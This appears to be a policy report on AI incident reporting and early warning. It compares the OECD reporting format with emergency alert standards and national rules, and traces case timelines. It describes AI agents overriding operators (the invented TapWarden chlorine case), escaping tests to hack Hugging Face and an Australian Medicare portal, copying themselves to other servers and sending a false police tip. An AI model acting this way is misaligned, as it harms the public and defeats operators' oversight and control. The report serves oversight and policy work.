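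By 10 p.m. the company's engineers think that every plant with the update is at risk. They have also found that operators must switch the pumps to local control and enter a safe dose before disconnecting the agent, because otherwise the pumps would stay at the last dose it set.

The engineer on call fills in the OECD's fields. The first seven are the required ones, and the engineer conscientiously adds eight more.

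| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI dosing agent overrides operators at waterworks |
| Description | After an update, TapWarden raised the chlorine dose at a waterworks and reversed the operators' corrections. |
| How the AI system is related | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Engineer at the developer; email address |
| Supporting material | Extract from the agent's log |
| Severity | Incident; serious hazard |
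| Harm type | Public interest/critical infrastructure |
| Date of first known occurrence | 12 March 2027 |
| Country where the incident occurred | Estonia |
| System name and version | TapWarden 4.2 |
| Developer | The Finnish company |
| Critical infrastructure | Water supply and wastewater management |
| Breadth of deployment | Widespread |
| Level of autonomy | High (human out of the loop) |
| Action taken | Mitigation: update withdrawn |

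This is a good incident report. A researcher reading it in June would know what failed, where, and how much freedom the agent had. The engineer ticked two severity levels, which the format allows, because the agent has already disrupted one plant and something worse could follow.

A duty officer in Stockholm may never see the report, because the country field is for places where the incident has occurred, and so far that is only Estonia. If Sweden's software filtered incoming reports by country, it would drop this one, even though Swedish plants have the same update.

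Suppose the officer does see it, at half past ten. The company has only stopped further plants from installing the update, and the agent is still running everywhere that already has it. But "Update withdrawn" sounds as if the danger has passed. The officer also can't tell from "widespread" which Swedish towns are affected. The engineers have learned not to shut the agent down, but the officer's obvious response is to ring every waterworks and tell it to do so.

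The officer also has to consider whether the report is genuine, because someone who wanted to disrupt Sweden's water supply could send a fake one and rely on the authorities' response to cause the disruption. The form has an email address but no telephone number, and the engineer is probably too busy to read email. The form also doesn't indicate whether the officer may forward the log to the waterworks, or whether a newer report has replaced this one.

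The engineer could have typed all of this into the description, and someone with experience of emergencies probably would have. But forms are partly meant for people without that experience, who are tired and on the phone with their boss. A language model could pick out the urgent parts of a long description, but it couldn't recover an instruction the engineer forgot to write.

In CAP, the same engineer would have to choose codes marking the message as a real alert with restricted distribution, about a threat that is immediate, severe and likely. The instruction about the pumps would have its own box, although the engineer could still leave it empty. If the company found at midnight that only plants with an older type of pump were in danger, it could send an update that replaced the first message, and the other plants could stand down. Cancellations work in the same way. In one OASIS scenario,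 officials cancel a mistaken warning, and automatic dialling systems stop delivering it.

CAP would need some adapting too. Its senders usually mark the danger zone on a map, as for a fire or a flood, but a TapWarden alert would need to list customers instead. CAP messages can include extra fields and link to attached files, so the OECD report could be attached for the regulator to read on Monday, after the officer had acted on the alert that night.

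### What the OECD set out to do

The OECD meant the format to specify data and never presented it as an alert, so measuring it against CAP is a little unfair. Perset and colleagues wanted comparable records so policymakers could learn from harm in other countries. They also wanted early agreement, because aligning national systems after governments had built them would be expensive. The format supplements national reporting rules and leaves each country to decide how to respond. A short form that almost anyone can complete is a sensible design for these purposes.

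The OECD was bolder in the blog post that introduced the format. It listed finding high-risk systems "faster" among the benefits, and ended by hoping for a swift response to incidents. Comparable records could help with that over weeks or months, but the waterworks needed a warning the same night. If five countries each recorded trouble with the same product between January and March, somebody could notice the pattern in April.

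Other users of the format may make more of its fields mandatory. A government that wanted an alert form could require the date, the country, the system, the developer and the actions taken. This would have changed nothing in the TapWarden case, because the engineer had filled in all five. The government would have to add fields for the time of sending, whether the event is continuing, urgency, certainty, instructions, who may read the message and its place in a sequence. It should probably also make some of the required fields optional, or at least accept "unknown" and "to follow" as answers, because in the first hour the engineer may not have a log to attach or know whether the AI system caused the trouble.

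The channel, rather than the form, should supply some of the missing items. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a website through which countries exchange information about nuclear incidents and emergencies. Only officials designated by governments or international organisations can use it. They log in with two-factor authentication, and the system encrypts what they exchange. More than 1,400 people from over 150 member states have accounts. On such a site, the login largely establishes who sent a message, whatever the form contains. The OECD, by contrast, envisages a public website where anyone can submit a report in its format.

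The required fields may also slow down the people best placed to warn. The TapWarden engineer had to tick "direct cause" next to the company's name in a document that might later be used in court. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that fear of legal exposure is a main reason why companies don't share incident records. He points out that a claimant's lawyer would look for written accounts of harm, and that many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. An engineer who needs a lawyer's approval to tick a box on a Friday night will send the report late. CAP has no required field about causes, so an alert in that format could go out before the lawyers had decided how to describe the event.

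### Two standards built on the format

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has already used the freedom to adapt the OECD's format, but its changes do little to suit the format to urgent alerts. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) turns the OECD's fields into a specification for software. It keeps the same seven required fields and adds an eighth, a version number, which identifies the edition of the specification that the sender used and does not mark updates to a report. The date is still optional, and it records the day but not the hour.

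The specification also contains errors. Its list of severity levels includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster", although a sender may add other text. The schema, which software would read, lacks several commas, so a program would reject it as printed. These errors are easy to fix, but governments would want to find them in an exercise rather than during an emergency.

The companion document, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), sets up a directory. Each entry gives the name, address and contact details of a resource such as an incident database, and can note any limits on access. The directory helps people find records but doesn't send them anything. The document also cites a breakdown of how cybersecurity specialists exchange information, which lists five activities: structuring the information, finding it and the people who hold it,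 establishing trust and agreeing on policy, making and answering requests, and assuring the integrity of the exchange. The OECD's format handles the structuring, and ETSI's directory helps with the finding. An alert system would also need the other three, and neither part of the specification provides a mechanism for them.

In spring 2025, the OECD also asked the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC to make its format an international standard. Michael Garris, the project editor, writes in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that work began that July, with a target date of October 2027. He describes a working draft with 36 data elements that stays compatible with the OECD's 29. The standard may turn out to be a better form, but Garris lists matters it does not cover, including who should report an incident, to whom, what would trigger a report, and who should run the system that receives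 it.

Security specialists object more specifically that the format lacks information defenders need when there is an attacker. In *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a 2025 guest post for the OECD, McGregor and Kathrin Grosse argue this using the example of people who alter their faces so that a home security camera no longer recognises them as human. To respond, defenders need to know how easy the trick is, how many people know about it, and whether other products share the same parts, but the OECD's format has no fields for any of this.

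Who should hear about a weakness also depends on how widely attackers know of it. Telling everyone helps defenders if attackers already know, but if hardly any do, it is safer to keep quiet until the supplier has a fix. The OECD format has an optional field for the steps to reproduce an incident, which would be very useful to defenders and attackers alike, but it has no field for restricting who reads the report.

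McGregor and Grosse suggest adding fields for security incidents only, so that someone reporting a biased hiring tool doesn't have to answer security questions. Alternatively, they suggest a separate process, with a clear route for passing cases across when a safety incident turns out to involve a weakness that someone could attack. ETSI lists a third part of its specification, a "security container", that may fill some of this gap. For urgent alerts, the route for passing cases across matters at least as much as the extra fields. The TapWarden engineer might well not know on Friday night whether the update was faulty or someone had tampered with it, and having to choose on the form would delay the report.

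### Still no way to submit a report

Perset and colleagues planned to let people submit reports to AIM in the new format and see how well it works, but none of these designs has had that test. According to the OECD's methodology page, the submission process was still in development on 2 December 2026, so it had received no reports. The page gives no opening date.

The monitor uses a language model to fill in some of the form's fields from published news stories. This is not evidence that an engineer could fill them in during an emergency, or that the engineer's employer would allow it.

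Opening the process would produce that evidence and give AIM a source of information other than the press, but it would not necessarily make the monitor fast. If anyone can submit reports, someone has to remove hoaxes, duplicates and advertising before they appear on an OECD website. Perset and colleagues suggest learning from the AI Incident Database, whose human vetting is careful but slow.

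## Who would have to send reports, and do their rules fit the OECD format?

The OECD can't oblige anyone to fill in its form. An OECD channel could therefore carry only what companies volunteer and what governments collect under their own rules, most of which are new. In December 2026 the main ones look like this:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to the authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
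| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
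| US federal guidance | Organisations that train or test advanced agents, to three federal agencies | No legal deadline | Voluntary |
| Australia's planned law | AI companies, to the government | Not yet set | Bill due in 2027 |

Only two of the seven bind anyone today. California has the shortest deadline, 24 hours, and its statute directs that report to the police or another public safety agency that can act on it. This is the nearest thing to an alert in any of these laws. But the duty applies only if the danger comes from an event that already qualifies as a "critical safety incident". *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which compares the American laws, finds that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same one.

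The fixed time limits also start only when a company learns of an event, which can be late with AI agents. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 24-hour rule would have shortened only the time between noticing the tip and telling the police, which was the smallest part of the delay.

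### Two routes in Europe

The EU has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. "High-risk" systems are those in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, or in products such as medical devices. Their providers (roughly, the companies that put them on the market) will have to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act. In 2026 the EU postponed those duties by a year or more, as the National Law Review explains, but kept the original timetable for the duties on general-purpose models.

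For the most powerful of those models, Article 55 of the Act requires reports "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

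The AI Office will also supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and receive serious incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These systems should include most of the agents that frontier developers sell. An alert system could connect to one office in Brussels more easily than to 27 sets of national authorities.

Many dangerous systems will still fall outside that arrangement. One example is TapWarden, the invented Finnish agent that overdosed chlorine at an Estonian waterworks in March 2027, before the high-risk duties apply. Even after those duties start, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit AI Act reports about water, gas and electricity systems to breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already cover disruption in those sectors.

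One of those laws is NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. An agent that overrides its operators would probably count as a significant incident under NIS2. If it does, the waterworks must send its national cyber response team or regulator an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. NIS2 also requires the authorities to inform other affected member states.

So the waterworks, which knows about its own pumps, has the faster reporting duty. The developer may have no duty to report, even though it knows that some sixty other plants have the same update. An international channel that accepted only AI reports would miss the Estonian warning unless someone linked the channel to the cybersecurity teams.

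### What has to go wrong before anyone must report?

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is the closest to the OECD's. It lists nearly the same harms, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but leaves out harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. Both definitions require that the harm has already happened.

The draft guidance makes the EU's thresholds more concrete, but mostly in ways that would help lawyers more than duty officers. To meet the threshold, damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, it contaminates water or destroys patient records that nobody can reconstruct. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's booking system overnight and staff restored everything by morning, the disruption would not count as irreversible, even if a warning would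 have been useful to other hospitals.

The draft also excludes harm that results when the people operating the system use it wrongly or unexpectedly, unless the provider could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. The OECD's format would cover more, because it has categories for both deliberate misuse and human error.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as a "serious incident" for general-purpose models. The Commission concedes in the draft that the Act defines the term only for AI systems. It has defined it for models in non-binding guidelines, which include cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition alone covers an episode like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, because nobody was hurt and the property damage was limited. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*,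 argue that the hack was reportable but that similar events in future may not be.

OpenAI did report the incident, but the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as covering Anthropic as well. The outcome may settle whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing by their developer. Until then, a company has a reasonable legal argument for not reporting such an escape.

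California's definition is narrower still. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. This is the only part of the law that resembles the OECD's "hazard", and very few events would fit it.

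The US federal government defines incidents by the agent's behaviour. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) was published by the national standards institute (NIST), the signals intelligence agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that maintain human oversight. Such an incident counts whether it happens during development, testing or use, even if it affects no one outside. They define a near miss separately, as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

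The word "uninstructed" excludes many cases, though. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so they do not regard its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The OECD's definition has no such exception. A hospital affected by the agent would want a warning whether or not the agent counted as instructed.

Australia seems to be heading in the same direction as Washington, but its rules would be legally binding. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has accepted a review's recommendation that companies must report "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). A new regulator could impose significant penalties. Misaligned behaviour can occur without harm, so the law could be the broadest of these reporting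 rules, depending on how the drafters define the term.

| Term | Must harm have occurred? | Near misses | Events in training or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "incident" | Yes | No | Yes, if harm follows |
| OECD "hazard" | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU "serious incident" | Yes | No | Disputed for general-purpose models |
| "Critical safety incident" (California; nearly the same in New York and Illinois) | In three of four categories | Only some cases of deception | Partly |
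| US federal "control incident" | No | Separate category | Yes |

These definitions leave large gaps. Suppose, for example, that an agent under test at a Californian company ignores its instructions, copies itself to another of the company's servers and carries on working there. Staff delete the copy within the hour. The federal agencies would class this as a control incident, and the OECD would class it as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. It probably isn't a serious incident under the EU's rules. California would require a report only if the agent had deceived its developer and raised the risk of a catastrophe. Only one of these rules would clearly bring the event to a government's attention, and compliance with that rule is voluntary.

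This is a serious weakness for alerts, because another company may be running a similar agent with similar controls, and the best time to warn it is before anyone gets hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* noted that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and used a working definition that included near misses. The newer rules have added definitions without producing a consensus.

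The OECD's terms are broad enough to cover nearly all of these incidents. An EU serious incident is usually an OECD serious incident, and many American control incidents are OECD hazards. Converting reports to the OECD format would lose some detail. For example, the required fields don't distinguish an agent that broke its limits unprompted from one that an attacker steered, although a sender could say which happened in the description.

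### Has any government adopted the format?

The EU has come closest to fitting the OECD format. In the draft guidance, the European Commission writes that its incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible", and it quotes the OECD's definitions in full. The Commission's web notice inviting comments on the draft, *AI Act* (2025), mentions both the OECD's monitor and its common reporting framework.

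But the Commission wrote its own forms. It published a draft template for high-risk systems in September 2025 and a second for the most powerful general-purpose models in November. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* links the second template to the EU's code of practice. The OECD has therefore influenced the EU's vocabulary more than its reporting forms. This is unsurprising because a regulator has to establish whether a company broke the law, and the OECD's form collects too little information for that.

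The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA instead explain their term "control incident" by contrasting it with NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is the target of the trouble, not its source.

There is no public sign of a national trial either. The format's entry in the OECD's register of AI policies, OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), describes it as active and non-binding and leaves the field for participating countries blank. The blank field is weak evidence, particularly since the entry was last updated in July 2025. But the OECD had invited national authorities to try the format in February 2025, and a government that had done so would have had little reason to hide it.

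Governments could get most of the benefit of a common format without adopting the OECD's form. Each national authority could keep its own template, and software could convert the shared items into OECD fields. A regulator in Seoul could then read a report from Brussels without learning EU law. The product, developer and type of harm would be fairly easy to convert, but severity would be harder because each system has a different threshold for "serious".

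### May an authority pass a report abroad?

Other countries can't use a report, even one in the right format, if the authority that holds it has to keep it secret. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. The article doesn't require them to share, and governments would have to negotiate the arrangements before an emergency. It also mentions foreign regulators but not international organisations, so lawyers would need to decide whether reports could be shared through an OECD website.

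SB 53 allows Californian officials to send reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. If a company reported to California that an AI agent was out of control in Estonian hospitals, the report would normally have to reach Estonia through the US federal government, unless the company told Estonia itself.

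The US government is still working out responsibilities for incident reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA list notifying the government among their ten practices, and Hoefer describes channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with all three agencies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in the autumn, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so this requirement seems to rest on political pressure for now.

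Political pressure from the White House can be effective, and CISA already issues joint warnings with foreign cybersecurity agencies. If developers report promptly to Washington, American officials could informally call an ally the same evening, but other governments would depend on those officials choosing to do so.

Inside the EU, the draft guidance suggests a more systematic approach. National authorities must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident they hear about. The draft describes the Commission's own role in one line, "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". The reports are apparently meant to feed an alert system, but the draft names no recipients, sets no deadline and does not cover countries outside the EU. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission calls the reporting duty an early warning system, meaning that authorities could spot harmful patterns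 early, which is closer to monitoring than to issuing urgent alerts.

### What companies already send to the OECD

Companies do send one kind of report directly to the OECD. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of large democracies agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At the G7's request, the OECD built the Hiroshima reporting framework, named after that code. Organisations voluntarily use the framework to describe publicly how they apply the code. The OECD published 25 of these reports in 2025.

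In late May 2026 it launched a simpler version, meant to attract smaller firms and companies that use AI without building it. This version has tick-box questions and space for explanation. Between June and September, 31 organisations reported. The seven themes include identifying risks, protecting information and labelling AI-generated content, and one theme covers governance and incident management.

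A company answering that part might explain who takes charge when a model misbehaves and whether it holds drills. It would not use its answer to report an incident, such as a model escaping, as it happened. Organisations can submit at any time, but the next cut-off for inclusion in an OECD analysis is 15 January 2027.

The answers give some idea of how ready companies are. OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a blog post of 1 December 2026 by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 describe specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe assessments that look beyond the model to the tools, data and connected systems an agent can reach. A duty officer would need that information to judge where an incident might spread.

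These are self-descriptions by companies that chose to take part, so the wider industry is probably less well prepared. The framework shows that some companies will send the OECD information about their risks without being legally required to. But they could spend weeks on the wording and have their lawyers read it first, and an urgent report, which wouldn't allow time for that, would be much harder to get.

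### Widening the duty to report

If the present rules miss most of the useful warnings, governments could change their reporting requirements. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara dated 18 September 2026, points out that the public learned of the year's agent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Californian officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below their threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

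Kara makes seven recommendations. The two that matter most for early warning would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal company use. Together they would cover the case of the agent that copied itself to another server. They would also generate many more reports, and someone would have to pick out the urgent ones.

A third proposal, more reliable attribution of agents, would help victims. A hospital that finds an unfamiliar agent in its network needs to know whose it is before it can contact anyone. At present the hospital can't identify the owner, and a developer that knows its agent has escaped may not know where it went. Attribution would put the two in touch within hours, and might do so even if the developer hadn't noticed the escape.

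The other recommendations are mostly about learning from incidents afterwards. Kara wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and plans, checked by authorities, for fixing failures. The last recommendation is a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. None of the seven recommendations deals with warning foreign governments.

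### When a warning becomes evidence

The fear of legal exposure that Sean McGregor describes grows as reports become more useful. Hoefer points out that a candid report can set out when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, which are much the same things a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove.

Under the AI Act, a company faces legal risk whether or not it reports an incident. Breaching the reporting duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Latham & Watkins also warns of civil claims from affected users. The Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. This may reassure an engineer, but it doesn't stop a claimant from quoting the report in court.

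The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a report against its sender if the sender meets certain conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank, proposed one for AI developers. It also suggested that developers could pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Aviation has long had a form of safe harbour. In the United States, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects their confidential safety reports, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for pilots who file promptly.

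Like NASA, the OECD can't fine anyone, and companies may find it easier to confide in than a regulator. But an alert is useful only if governments receive it, and governments include regulators and prosecutors. Companies that report would therefore need protection under national law in every country that received the alert, or at least an agreement on what recipients could do with it.

It is harder to decide how much protection reports should get. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but does not stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy. A full safe harbour would go further and might deprive someone injured by an AI system of the best evidence of what the company knew. A careless company could also protect itself by reporting everything.

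Governments could reduce that conflict by keeping only the urgent first message out of court. On the Friday night, the TapWarden engineer needs to write that the agent is overdosing chlorine, which plants have the update and how to disconnect the agent safely. Investigators can establish later why the company released the update without enough testing. Claimants would lose little because they could still use the logs and internal emails, and the company's lawyers would have less reason to delay the warning.

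However, fear of the courts may not be the main cause of delay. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. When OpenAI apologised for taking a month to tell Canberra about its agent's breach of the Medicare statistics portal, it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. A safe harbour would not stop companies from waiting until the facts are complete. Article 73 of the AI Act addresses this more directly by letting a provider send an incomplete first report where necessary to meet the deadline.

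## Would the OECD's tools have warned anyone in the AI agent incidents of 2026?

OpenAI's month of silence was only part of the delay in the Medicare case. On 23 November 2026 the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, so outsiders can trace how the warning was passed on almost hour by hour. Australia and the United States are both OECD members, so the case is a fair test of what the OECD's tools could have done.

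### Ninety-seven days

In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the Australian government, the agent retrieved some non-public data but no personal information. Neither Services Australia, which runs the website, nor the country's security agencies noticed, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

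Most of the dates below come from the tabled documents, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. The accounts of the call to the signals directorate (Australia's cyber intelligence agency) and the first contact with OpenAI come from the Guardian's reporting, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
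|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, and the agency tells the signals directorate | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
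| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public | 97 |

(Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States. The announcement has the same problem. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) carries a time of 8.51 p.m. on 23 September, but by then it was Thursday morning in Canberra.)

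OpenAI logged the breach after 54 days and sent the email 29 days later. The public heard about the breach 14 days after that. The documents show only that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, so the first interval may have been slightly shorter and the second slightly longer.

More than half of the delay came before anyone knew there was something to report. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs after a different incident, the Hugging Face hack in July. It knew about the breach by mid-August, but Australia didn't find out until 10 September. The news then took five days to get from the Australian agency that received it to the signals directorate, and nine to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator.

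### How many days could each tool have saved?

The answer depends on whom the warning was for. Australia's senior officials heard on about day 92. Other governments, unless someone told them privately, heard on day 97 with everyone else. These are rough upper limits on how much sooner each group could have known:

| Measure | Australia's senior officials | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| The OECD's monitor | 0 days | 0 days |
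| The OECD's reporting format | A few days, if it had sped up checking | 0 days |
| A directory of contact points | 9 days | 0 days |
| Alerts between governments | 0 days, unless Washington knew first | 9 days |
| A prompt first report from OpenAI | 29 days | 0 days, unless Australia passed it on |
| The last three together | 38 days | 43 days |

Only the first two rows exist at the OECD today, and they save the least. Nothing in the table touches the first 54 days.

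The monitor relies on published news, and there was none before 24 September. Its software processes events that are one to four days old, so the earliest record would have appeared between 25 and 28 September, on day 98 at best. By then, any government following the news already knew. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese also described the breach in a speech at the UN, so foreign diplomats could hear about it from the prime minister before the monitor could have recorded it.

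Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If the newspaper hadn't asked, the OECD's monitor might still have no public report of the incident to find.

The monitor would be more useful to someone studying the Medicare case afterwards, though even that person would have to search for the relevant records. OpenAI apologised on 29 September, the government published its review's recommendations on 10 November, and the documents came out on 23 November. Because the monitor collects articles over a four-day window, each of these events could easily become a separate record. The hour-by-hour account of who knew what, which is probably the most useful part for designing an alert system, came out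 last.

### Was the email a bad message?

The OECD's reporting framework would not have added much to the account OpenAI's security team gave. In five paragraphs, the team described the weakness, said what the model had read and what it apparently hadn't, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. That covers most of the information required in the framework's seven mandatory fields.

The OECD format might have made it clearer what OpenAI was reporting. OpenAI presented the email as notice of a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia responded by checking whether the weakness was real, as an agency should with a tip from a stranger. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already used the weakness to get in. The OECD form would have required the sender to mark an AI system as the direct cause and choose a severity level, and someone skimming an inbox might have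 escalated that sooner.

The severity level would have given little reason to hurry. The breach was over and nobody was hurt, so the sender would have picked "incident" or perhaps only "hazard". But the weakness was still there on 10 September, and anyone else who found it could have used it. This made the message more urgent than the harm so far would suggest, and the OECD's format doesn't record urgency.

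Checking the email also took longer than necessary. The security team found it on a Friday afternoon, began its initial validation on Monday and had an answer on Tuesday. A channel restricted to named senders would have shown immediately whether the message came from OpenAI. The team would still have needed to test the weakness, but OpenAI had offered to help with that, and Services Australia didn't accept the offer until 22 September. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, told reporters that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI that day.

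### The wrong inbox

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. Canberra time, which was 9.42 a.m. on a working day in San Francisco. It went to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and missed the email on 10 September, so it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

Information Age reports that Services Australia's Cyber Security Operation Centre runs around the clock, and that its analysts worked on the case overnight once they had it. If the OpenAI employee had been able to look up a telephone number for the centre, or for a single national contact point, someone could have read the message before dawn on the 10th.

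A national contact point would probably have helped with the following week too. OpenAI's agent may have compromised three government systems besides the Medicare portal, and an office working across government could have told all the agencies concerned. It would also have had the standing to alert the cyber coordinator urgently. Services Australia, a benefits agency, responded as a careful agency would to a possible flaw in one of its websites.

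Neither of the OECD's tools includes a list of this kind. ETSI's directory would have helped OpenAI find where to file an incident report, but not whom to call.

A fair objection to putting much weight on a directory is that OpenAI already had ways to reach the Australian government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, in September, and Marles said that Altman didn't mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, or may have assumed that the security team was handling it. Either way, a company that badly wanted the government to know could have told it without a directory. A directory is more useful to the employee who has to send the warning and has never met a minister.

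### Who could have alerted whom?

A government can alert others to an incident only after it learns of the incident itself. Because OpenAI is an American company, the US government could in principle have heard first and warned the Australian government, but no US federal law clearly required OpenAI to report the incident. The first government known to have heard was therefore the one whose portal the agent had entered.

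If the Australian government had alerted its partners on 15 September, as soon as the security team confirmed the weakness, they would have heard 88 days after the breach but nine days before the press. The alert would still have been worthwhile, because an agent looking for figures on medical spending could well have tried other countries' health statistics. A Canadian or New Zealand ministry could have used those nine days to search its logs and question OpenAI.

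Much more time could have been saved in August. If OpenAI had sent a short first notice on the day it logged the breach, and a staffed contact point had received it, Australia's leaders would have known 38 days sooner. Most of that gain depends on the company deciding to report, which no alert channel can ensure. In mid-September OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. That may lead to earlier notices, but OpenAI would still decide for itself when it knew enough to send one.

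### The hack that OpenAI did report

The Hugging Face incident went differently because both a regulator and the public heard about it. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI's models got out of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI disclosed the hack publicly and, as Bastians and Herbosch note, also told the EU's AI Office.

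The AI Office then acted, but slowly. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI here means general-purpose AI, not the partnership). OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing, handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' reporting.

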